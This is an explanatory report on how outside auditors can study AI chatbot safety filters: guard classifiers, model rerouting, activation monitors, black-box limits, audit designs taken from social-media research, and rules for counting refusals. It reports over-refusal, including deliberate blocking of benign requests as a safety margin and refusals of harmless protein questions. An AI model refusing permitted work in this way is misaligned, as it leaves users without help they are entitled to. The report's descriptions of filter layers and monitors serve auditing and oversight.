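# What outside audits can establish about AI safety filters

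## Safety filters and what an outsider can observe

A safety filter is any part of a deployed AI product that stops, replaces or alters a request or an answer on safety or policy grounds. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have several. Some are meant to keep people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while others deal with self-harm, sexual content or content that a country's law forbids. A block occurs when a filter withholds what the user asked for, by an explicit refusal, an error message or the removal of an answer.

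Companies publish an outline of their safety filters but keep most details private. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because published details can help people break the safeguards (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). But it means that journalists, academics and campaign groups must rely mainly on sending prompts and recording the responses.

### The path of a request

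A chatbot's response to a question about how a toxin damages nerve cells depends first on the user's account and then on the wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a new model in September, describes stricter rules for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18, more cautious refusals for accounts it rates as higher-risk, and looser limits for vetted biologists and security researchers. If an organization using the API, the interface for other people's software, repeatedly sends requests that hit high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access to the model. The rules also vary by country. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese requirement that generated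 content reflect "core socialist values".

The system then checks the input, often with a guard model, a separate classifier that examines requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic describes the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, as smaller AI systems that detect harmful outputs or requests for protected biology tasks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the student's question, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, applies a severity threshold to each category of risk in both prompts and answers. Its customers can reconfigure the filters, so two products that use the same model may block different things.

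The product also chooses which model answers, and it is not always the one the user picked. In an early example, OpenAI announced that it might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found no indication that this routing operates when a researcher queries GPT-4o through the API. On Claude's Fable models, flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, both less capable models. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no substitute model.

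Whichever model receives the student's question also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. The model may then decline to answer because its developer trained it to, which is called a trained refusal. Company statistics often cover only this layer. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores do not predict how often ChatGPT users will be blocked.

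The last filters check the model's answer. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI has classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks it. A two-stage system also scans all conversations. A fast classifier looks for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content and passes what it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high.

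A block can occur before the main model runs, in the model's own reply, or after part of an answer has appeared. A change of model or a restrictive system prompt can also produce a soft refusal, a reply that evades, dilutes or replaces what the user wanted without disclosing it.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin", and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. If the student's toxin question is blocked, an outsider can't tell from the block alone whether the classifier made a mistake or the company accepted such blocks as a tradeoff.

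### What comes back and what stays hidden

App users see text and sometimes a notice, while developers see more. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually includes a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though the category can be empty. The refusal may arrive before any output or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. OpenAI tends to use errors instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a dedicated error code that can appear partway through a streamed answer, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives another for requests that a different system stops. It is harder to establish how far such codes are evidence of separate components.

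Delay is observable as well. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check may slow a response, and adds that a notice of a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total waiting time for a product with external filters as

L = T(prompt filter) + T(model) + T(response filter) + 2T(network)

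The terms add up because each step has to wait for the one before it. An outsider who times the replies can measure only the total, L, and not the individual terms. A fast reply also doesn't rule out a filter. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, while their own detector, which reads the main model's activations as it runs, took less than one millisecond.

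Outsiders cannot see the scores that classifiers assign, the rules and thresholds, the system prompt, the logs, or much of the routing. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool that returns scores, but its *Safety best practices* lists the tool separately from the safeguards that the company applies itself, so those scores cannot be used to explain why ChatGPT blocked something. Outsiders also cannot see what ordinary people ask. An auditor can therefore calculate the share of a chosen set of prompts that the system blocks, but cannot convert it into the share of real requests that are blocked.

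Outsiders sometimes can't tell that a safeguard has acted. In June 2026, Anthropic's developer account announced that flagged requests about developing advanced AI models would from then on switch visibly to Opus 4.8 (the post is reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). Anyone testing Fable 5 before that change could have recorded an altered answer as an ordinary one.

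Researchers call this position black-box access. The outsider can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights (the model's learned parameters), code, scores or logs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) ranks this as the lowest level of access to a model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities of different words, and white-box access gives a full view. The paper puts access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

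Sources define the levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts logs and system prompts as grey-box material, whereas the table of access levels by Brundage and colleagues puts logs outside the box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses three levels, each pairing a degree of model access with a degree of information. For filters, a simpler division is enough. Partial access means some view behind the interface, and full access means the weights, code, scores, rules and logs.

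OpenAI gave partial access to the four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards before release. Their testing interface reported blocking decisions at different stages of the filter, which ordinary users never see. Whether an audit needs such access is in dispute, but Casper and colleagues are surely right that outsiders without it cannot study the input filter or the output filter separately.

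### Audits, benchmarks and adversarial tests

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. They distinguish internal auditors, external auditors whom the company hires, and third-party auditors whom it does not. A journalist or academic who tests a chatbot on their own initiative is a third-party auditor. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information, so under their definition a black-box study of ChatGPT would be a more limited kind of assessment. Researchers who study refusals, including Dai and colleagues, commonly use "audit" in the broader sense.

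A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing what models can do, and a filter mostly gets in the way of that comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 22.8 percent of the tasks that it answered itself, and the product passed 17.6 percent of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a composite of 22.0 percent. If the composite is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of them. Someone measuring the model's ability would want to exclude the diverted tasks, but an auditor of the filter would study them, asking next which tasks they were and whether Anthropic's stated policy covers them.

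Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a search for inputs that defeat a safeguard. A success shows that the safeguard can fail, but it reveals very little about how often ordinary users run into failures, because the tester was looking for exceptions. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues note that the results depend on the testers' skill, and that the worst behavior found is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Audits may borrow prompts from benchmarks and methods from red-teaming, but they also need a criterion and an account of how the auditor chose the prompts.

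### A model of the outcome

Let p(x, u, i, t) be the probability that the system blocks prompt x when user u sends it through interface i on date t. The auditor never sees p. Each probe, a single test prompt, shows only whether the system blocked it that time. Repeating the same probe may give a different result, because language models choose their words partly at random and because conditions on the company's servers vary. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that swap in weaker models under heavy load without telling anyone.

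In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through both the ChatGPT website and the API, matching the settings as closely as they could. They were studying medical advice and did not measure blocks, but they did measure something similar, which was how often a model used the phrases "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. GPT-5.4 did this in 42.0 percent of API answers and 24.7 percent of ChatGPT answers.

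Some features of the answers varied widely by chance. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question twice through the same interface, the web pages it cited overlapped by only 17 to 18 percent on average, compared with 10.9 percent across interfaces. The medical content varied much less. Some interface effects also changed direction between versions, so a correction based on one version may not work for the next. GPT-5.3 asked users for more information more often on the website than through the API, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Fifty questions about one company's products cannot establish how large such effects are for filters, but they do show that an API result does not automatically describe the website.

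There are documented reasons to expect safety filters to work differently depending on how a user reaches the model. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Chat Completions, one of its older developer interfaces. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has testing software that can automatically switch to another Claude model after a block. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that this switch works only on Anthropic's own API, not when the same model runs on the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. The same blocked request could therefore end in an answer on Anthropic's API and a refusal on one of those clouds.

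The date of an audit matters because companies adjust their systems without saying so. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content rise substantially in August 2025, with no announcement.

Probes can affect each other. After a Claude conversation on the API has fallen back to another model, Anthropic may send its later turns straight to that model for about an hour. OpenAI may move an account that trips its monitors into a more restrictive configuration. A tester who sends hundreds of sensitive prompts from one account may therefore be treated differently by the end of the study than at the start. The notation can represent this if u includes the account's history and x includes the whole conversation so far, but the study's design also has to account for it.

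An outsider also cannot tell from p alone which layers a product has. Suppose the input check blocks a prompt 10 percent of the time, the model refuses 20 percent of what gets through, and the output check stops 5 percent of the remaining answers. An answer reaches the user with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, so p, the probability that no answer does, is about 0.32. A product with no guard models and a main model that refuses 32 percent of the time would have almost the same p.

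Auditors make seven kinds of claim about filters, and each of them says something different about p.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred | On at least one occasion the system answered a request that its policy forbids, or blocked one that its policy allows |
| A rate | The average of p over a stated set of prompts has a certain value |
| A difference | p is not the same for two prompts, users or interfaces that are otherwise alike |
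| A threshold | The filter gives requests a score, and blocks those above a certain value |
| A structure | Particular components, in a particular order, produce p |
| A change | p moved between two dates |
| An absence of failures | p is 1, or very close to it, for every forbidden request of some kind |

One well-documented exchange can be enough to show that a failure occurred. Estimating the failure rate requires many samples and a defensible choice of prompts, and a claim that there are no failures also covers requests the auditor never sent.

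## Audit designs and how they have held up on online platforms

The methods for collecting this evidence come from research on discrimination. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. In a later version, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily or Lakisha and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way.

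They also noted that an audit of an algorithm, unlike a housing audit, usually targets one company, which has the means and often the motive to resist. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. Similarly, an employer who sees through a fake résumé removes only one observation, but a company that recognizes its auditors can spoil the whole study.

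### Five designs

The code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm itself, is the most direct of the five designs that Sandvig and colleagues describe. They expected little from it, even where companies cooperate, because harmful code rarely contains a line that openly orders discrimination and its effects depend on the input data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. For a chatbot, a code audit would cover the filter's rules, the system prompt and the guard model's weights. An auditor could learn a lot from the rules, including the value of a threshold. But nobody can tell from reading a guard model's weights which requests it blocks, so the auditor would still have to run prompts through it.

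Researchers can also survey a platform's users or ask them to share their queries and results. This captures real use without disturbing the platform. But the researchers assign nothing at random, so if poorer users get worse search results, they can't establish why. The sample also needs to include enough people from every affected group. Survey answers often depend on memory, which is unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50 percent in other surveys that compared people's reports with their actual behavior.

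Donated conversation logs would avoid the memory problem for chatbots and let an auditor count blocks per real request. But people who have asked about suicide or drugs, topics on which safety filters matter most, are probably among the least willing to share their logs.

In a scraping audit, a script sends many queries to the platform and records the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 "micro-genres" in Netflix's recommendation system. The script does not imitate a user's behavior, so the results show what the platform returns to those queries, not what users ordinarily see.

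Dai and colleagues built a refusal monitor, which is a scraping audit of chatbots. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues, then asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat them. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across models. Very few people ask a chatbot to repeat Wikipedia text, so these rates are a poor guide to how often users meet a refusal, but they are more useful for comparisons. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

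Sandvig and colleagues thought scraping was weak evidence about causes because the researcher doesn't manipulate anything. That objection applies less to chatbots, since a script can randomly vary a prompt's wording and measure the effect. But the script can't vary the user's age or history through an API that has no such information.

Test accounts, which Sandvig and colleagues call sock puppets, fill this gap. Researchers create accounts to represent different kinds of user and control what each one does. They can then attribute a difference in treatment to the one feature they varied, including sensitive features such as poverty or HIV status that real people may not want to discuss. Political scientists have used accounts they created to study Chinese internet censorship. However, test accounts feed false data into the platform and usually break its terms of service, and some platforms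 have sued their auditors. An auditor would need test accounts to check the stricter chatbot rules that OpenAI has for minors. Because OpenAI predicts some users' ages, such an account might have to behave like a teenager's as well as list a teenager's date of birth.

The last design replaces the automated accounts with paid or volunteer recruits who carry out tasks that the researchers set. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of the five, partly because rules against bots don't apply to people. Its main drawback is cost. In a chatbot audit, recruits could also send assigned prompts from accounts they have used for years, which is a further advantage, although the researchers could randomize only the prompts and not the account histories. Recruits would take some risk, since a company may restrict an account that sends prohibited requests.

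### Unrealistic accounts

A test account is informative only if the platform treats it as it would treat a comparable person. Researchers have examined this problem most closely on YouTube, where critics accused the recommendations of radicalizing viewers. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 test accounts. Some earlier audits had used accounts with no viewing history. This team trained its accounts first to make them more realistic, according to Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*. According to UC Davis, the recommended videos mostly matched the account's ideology, and those for right-leaning accounts often came from channels that promote extremism or conspiracy theories.

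Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that audits with artificial viewing patterns cannot show whether the algorithm leads people to extreme videos, because someone who ignored every recommendation might have watched equally extreme ones. Studies of real users are also limited, because they record what people clicked on but not what they would have watched without the recommendations.

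The researchers gave test accounts the viewing histories of real people. They selected 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing had been recorded by the market research company Nielsen. Heavy viewers of far-right channels are rare, so the researchers included far more of them than a random sample would contain. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the third chose at random from the homepage.

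The researchers gave every video a partisanship score, based on its channel, and defined the user's preference as

preference = score of the videos the person chose − score of the videos a recommendation-following account watched

This number would be negative if the algorithm were pushing people toward extremes, but on average it was positive for all three rules. It was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, although that group supplied only 17 of the histories.

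The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because YouTube could recommend extreme videos to right-leaning viewers and still recommend fewer than those viewers would have picked themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues have the better evidence about what the algorithm causes, because they measured both sides of that comparison. But they compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have altered YouTube's response, and they had no viewing histories from phones. They ran the tests in early 2023, so the result does not cover YouTube before its 2019 algorithm change.

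A similar design could work for safety filters. An auditor could replay a donated conversation from two accounts up to a certain point, then vary a single message. But replaying a conversation is harder than replaying a list of videos, because the chatbot writes half of it and may answer differently each time. Developers using an API can often avoid this problem by supplying the earlier replies themselves, but users of the public website normally can't.

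The YouTube experiment also gives auditors a reason to be careful about reusing accounts. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 videos, but some still appeared on the homepage after 90. An account's history may therefore affect one part of a product for much longer than another, and an auditor who checks only the part where the effect fades first could wrongly conclude that it is gone everywhere.

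### Short shelf life

Even a careful audit may describe a system that no longer exists. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier audits of the app's main feed, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). The work took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of the database, and the link to the other team's code did not work. TikTok had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the work.

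In January and February 2025, a later audit ran new accounts in pairs. One account in each pair was a control, while the other had a different location, watched some videos for longer, or liked videos or followed their creators. Each account was meant to complete four sessions of 250 videos. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new audit watch time mattered more than following. Feeds had also become more varied. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were on average 10 percent similar, compared with 35 percent in the earlier study.

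TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are other explanations. Mosnar and colleagues used EU privacy law to request the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts had no record of the likes and follows. These records were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The algorithm may therefore have ignored the actions whose influence the audit was trying to measure.

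The old results may also have been wrong, because in some of the earlier tests, accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposedly interested in than other videos. The supply of videos had also changed. The earlier teams did not release the videos their accounts saw, so nobody can now separate a change in the algorithm from a change in what people post.

The choice of measure made a large difference too. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds by their hashtags, first with a strict measure and then with one that counted two videos as similar if they shared a single tag. On the strict measure, feeds from most of the other countries were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. On the lenient measure, their similarity to American feeds was around 65 percent, compared with 80 to 90 percent among American feeds. Location mattered on both measures,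 but its effect looked much larger on the strict one. Auditors of filters make an equivalent choice when they decide whether to count a soft refusal as a block.

TikTok banned five of the accounts toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterward. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the test. They suspect that the bans were partly due to the proxy servers, which make a computer appear to be in another country, because some were not in the country the provider had indicated. Proxies in the wrong country would undermine a comparison between countries even if no account were banned, and would also undermine an audit that used them to test whether a chatbot applies different rules in different places.

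Chatbot audits should be much easier to repeat than the TikTok studies were, provided the auditors publish their prompts, settings and raw answers. Anyone with the prompts can send them again years later, while nobody can show TikTok's algorithm the videos of 2021 again. This advantage is smaller for products that search the web, because a filter may react to a page that did not exist the first time. A prompt's meaning can also change with the news.

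### Unknown denominators

Another difficulty in auditing moderation is finding the right total to divide by. Facebook requires advertisers in many countries to declare ads about elections, politics or social issues. It reviews ads before they run and takes down undeclared political ads that it discovers later. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of this later enforcement in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*. Between July 2020 and February 2021, they aimed to scrape Facebook's public Ad Library every 24 hours, and they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it.

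Facebook flagged 72,678 of these ads as political but undeclared. Three of the researchers labeled a random sample of 300 flagged ads from the United States, using Facebook's own definition. They judged 65 to be political and 166 not to be, and could not settle on an answer for the other 69. The researchers applied the U.S. error rate worldwide and reported that 45 percent of the flags were correct, a measure called precision. This figure counts every disputed ad as a correct flag. Counting the disputed ads as errors lowers precision to 22 percent.

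Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody can label 30 million ads by hand. The researchers used a shortcut. Facebook's policy requires advertisers that are clearly political to declare all their ads, so any undeclared ad from such a page breaks the rules whatever its content. They found 116,963 ads of this kind that Facebook had not flagged. Recall, the share of undeclared political ads that Facebook caught, was then

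recall = 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) ≈ 0.22

where 32,487 is the estimated number of correct flags. With the disputed ads counted as errors, recall would be about 12 percent. The conclusion that enforcement was poor survives either way, but the exact figures depend heavily on how one handles ambiguous cases.

The shortcut does not catch undeclared political ads from pages that are not clearly political. The researchers also missed about a quarter of the political ads they later found through Facebook's research interface. On other platforms too, research data do not always match the public pages. Averages also do not show how much countries differ. Among clearly political pages, the rate of undetected ads was up to 53 times as high in some countries as in the United States. A chatbot audit conducted only in English could easily miss such a difference.

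The biggest gap is the ads that never ran. Facebook said it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March 1 and Election Day because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process, though some may have been repeated attempts to submit the same ad. Because outsiders cannot see the rejected ads, the 22 percent recall applies only to ads that got past the first review, and nobody outside Facebook could calculate recall for the whole system.

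Two audits can also appear to disagree because they use different denominators. Le Pochat and colleagues found that 55 percent of flags were wrong. They cite an experiment by Matias and colleagues, who submitted 238 ads of their own and found that Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of them, or 4.2 percent. The first figure is a share of flagged ads, and the second is a share of harmless ads. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 ads are harmless and a filter wrongly blocks 4.2 percent of them, which is about 40. If it also catches 33 of the 50 political ads, then 40 of its 73 blocks, or 55 percent, are mistakes. Critics of a safety filter could therefore quote the higher percentage and its defenders the lower one, and both would be correct.

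Auditors who write or collect their own test messages know exactly how many they tested, but those messages may not represent what people actually post. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, the chat filter that the live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers. They set up streams that nobody else would see and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. One bot posted the messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices about those that AutoMod had held back.

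At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 percent of the hateful messages. It caught 41 percent in one dataset, 19 percent in another, and only 6 or 7 percent in the two that consist mainly of implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation. The overall figure therefore depends on how many messages came from each dataset, and none of these percentages is the share of hateful messages that AutoMod catches on Twitch.

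The researchers had better evidence about why AutoMod missed so many hateful messages. They took 110 that it had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked every one. Since the rest of each message stayed the same, the slurs must have caused the blocking. This conclusion doesn't depend on the mix of messages on Twitch.

They also tested for over-blocking. Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences around them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, compared with only about 16 percent of the harmless messages in the main datasets. AutoMod handles this kind of sentence badly, and Twitch's own guidelines should allow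 at least the empowering ones. But the researchers designed these sentences to be difficult, so the higher rates do not measure how much harmless chat Twitch blocks.

Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor produced a notice from AutoMod. Most of them contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that an undocumented filter removed them before AutoMod checked them. The researchers could notice this only because Twitch reports AutoMod's decisions separately. On a chatbot website that displays the same refusal for every kind of block, they could not have told the two filters apart. Twitch also kept banning the bots, even though they stayed within its limits on message frequency, and the team created 30 developer accounts as a result.

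### Changes during the study

A change in the system can affect a study even when it has access to real users and assigns them at random. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that researchers ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. They assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization did not change significantly over three months.

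*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta altered the "normal" feed by making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23. Meta intended these "break-glass" measures to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, said that Facebook had publicly stated that it changed the algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely.

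Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the measures. In that dataset, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The temporary measures may therefore account for a considerable part of that difference.

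A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have changed the result. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1. If the measures had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, without them. The usual algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22 percent instead of 41. This probably overstates the correction, because the drop began only on November 3, when the experiment was nearly half over. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have inflated their estimate of the drop. The original study may well be right that the algorithm reduces untrustworthy content, but wrong about how much it does so in ordinary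 times.

Random assignment still allowed a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the algorithm that Facebook was running that autumn. But the result does not necessarily describe the algorithm Facebook ran before or afterward, and other researchers cannot easily correct for the difference. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's "break glass" measures* explains that a leaked congressional memo describes 12 of the 63 measures and gives their dates, but the full list is not public.

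The emergency measures were especially damaging to the comparison because they changed how Facebook ranked posts, which affected the algorithmic feed but not the chronological one. An auditor who compares two chatbots, or a website with an API, runs the same risk, since a company may adjust only one of them. Testing both at the same time does not remove this risk, but repeating a fixed set of prompts on each throughout the study may reveal a sudden change in one of them.

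## Deciding what counts as a blocked request

An auditor's estimate of how often a chatbot blocks requests can vary widely depending on which replies count as blocks. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein research to 19 models, five times each, and sorted the 13,389 replies into five classes. The models refused directly in 29.1 percent of cases and indirectly, by deflecting or changing the task, in another 1.1 percent, for a total of 30.2 percent. Adding replies that were empty, cut off or off topic raises the rate to 31.5 percent, and adding partial answers raises it to 47.3 percent.

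The paper also defines its main refusal rate in two ways. The methods section combines direct refusals with unresponsive replies, while the results section combines direct and indirect refusals. In this case the choice changes the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The rule for counting partial answers matters more when comparing types of prompt than when comparing models. A third of the prompts concerned harmless human proteins, and another third concerned toxins and proteins from especially dangerous organisms. When partial answers aren't counted as refusals, the models refused 20.0 percent of the harmless group and 41.8 percent of the dangerous group, a ratio of about 2. When they are counted, the figures are 38.0 and 55.3 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the rule matters less to an auditor who only wants to know which model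 refuses most.

### Five outcomes

Auditors need to distinguish at least five outcomes. Each has borderline cases, even for harmless requests.

| Outcome | Definition | A borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The chatbot states that it will not do what the user asked | Asked for a limerick about a mayor, it replies that it can't mock real people, then writes a mild one anyway |
| Soft refusal | The chatbot evades, dilutes or replaces the task without disclosing this | Asked which of two tax plans is better, it describes both and does not choose |
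| Partial answer | The chatbot does a recognizable part of the task and omits the rest | Asked to summarize a crime novel, it skips the murder |
| Technical error | The user gets an error message or nothing at all | A question about gas attacks in the First World War produces an error, but works a minute later |
| Plain incapacity | The chatbot lacks the information, tool or skill it would need | Asked about a local candidate, it replies that it has no current information, although the product can search the web |

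Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sensibly judge each response by whether the chatbot did the task, regardless of what it announced, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which failed to comply in 77 percent of cases, complied partly in 4 percent and complied fully in 17 percent.

In the remaining 2 percent, an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. Li and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis of refusals, whereas Weidener and colleagues counted such errors as direct refusals. This choice could greatly change the measured refusal rates for some companies' models. In a separate test by Weidener and colleagues, four Anthropic models refused all 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, and every refusal came as a filter code. An auditor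 who excluded filter codes would count no refusals by these models on those prompts.

Soft refusals need written rules as well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it deflects without offering any substance, or if it responds to a harmful request on topic but leaves out the usable details. It counts a reply as ambiguous if the chatbot only asks the user to clarify a harmless request. Another team could just as reasonably call an answer without usable details a partial answer. Auditors should therefore publish a separate count for each kind of reply, so that readers can apply a different rule.

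### Phrase lists, classifiers, AI judges and people

The easiest way to label thousands of replies is to search them for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies that people had also labeled. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It wrongly flagged only about four of the other 106, so it gave a refusal rate of about 29 percent, compared with 47 percent from the human labels.

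Phrase lists can also count helpful answers as refusals. The list in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) included ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, which can appear in helpful answers too. It flagged half of a sample of 200 replies, more than the human labelers did. Even one false match can matter when refusals are rare. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used 14 phrases and recorded three refusals among 250 harmless prompts. One of the three was a good answer, so the true rate was 0.8 percent instead of 1.2.

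Lists of refusal phrases also become outdated. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90 percent of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0 to 4 percent of refusals from those released by early 2026. Counting refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would therefore show a steep fall even if the models blocked the same requests.

Trained classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, usually do better. The one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* caught 87 of the 94 refusals, though it also wrongly flagged 13 other replies. Researchers often report such results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

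kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The classifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 between the human labelers. The phrase list's kappa with the human labels was 0.54.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard agreed with human labelers about whether a reply was a refusal in 96.3 percent of cases, and a phrase list agreed in 90.0 percent. The gap between the two methods depends on which replies researchers include, and these figures leave out the hardest cases because they cover only replies on which the labelers agreed with one another.

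An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the labeling rules in a prompt, so it can follow a new rule without retraining. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which matched the human decision about compliance on 95 of 100 replies. It was less reliable on finer questions, such as whether a refusal also supplied a safe alternative (83 percent agreement, with a kappa of 0.61). Weidener and colleagues used three AI judges from companies whose models they were not testing, which guards against a judge favoring its own company's models. In the main run, the three judges each gave a different label to 257 of 12,684 replies. In all but one of these cases, they agreed that the model had refused but disagreed about the type of refusal.

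AI judges have safety filters too. GPT-5.5 declined to label 0.5 percent of the replies that Li and colleagues gave it. The missing labels could bias a study, since a judge is probably most likely to decline the replies with the most sensitive material.

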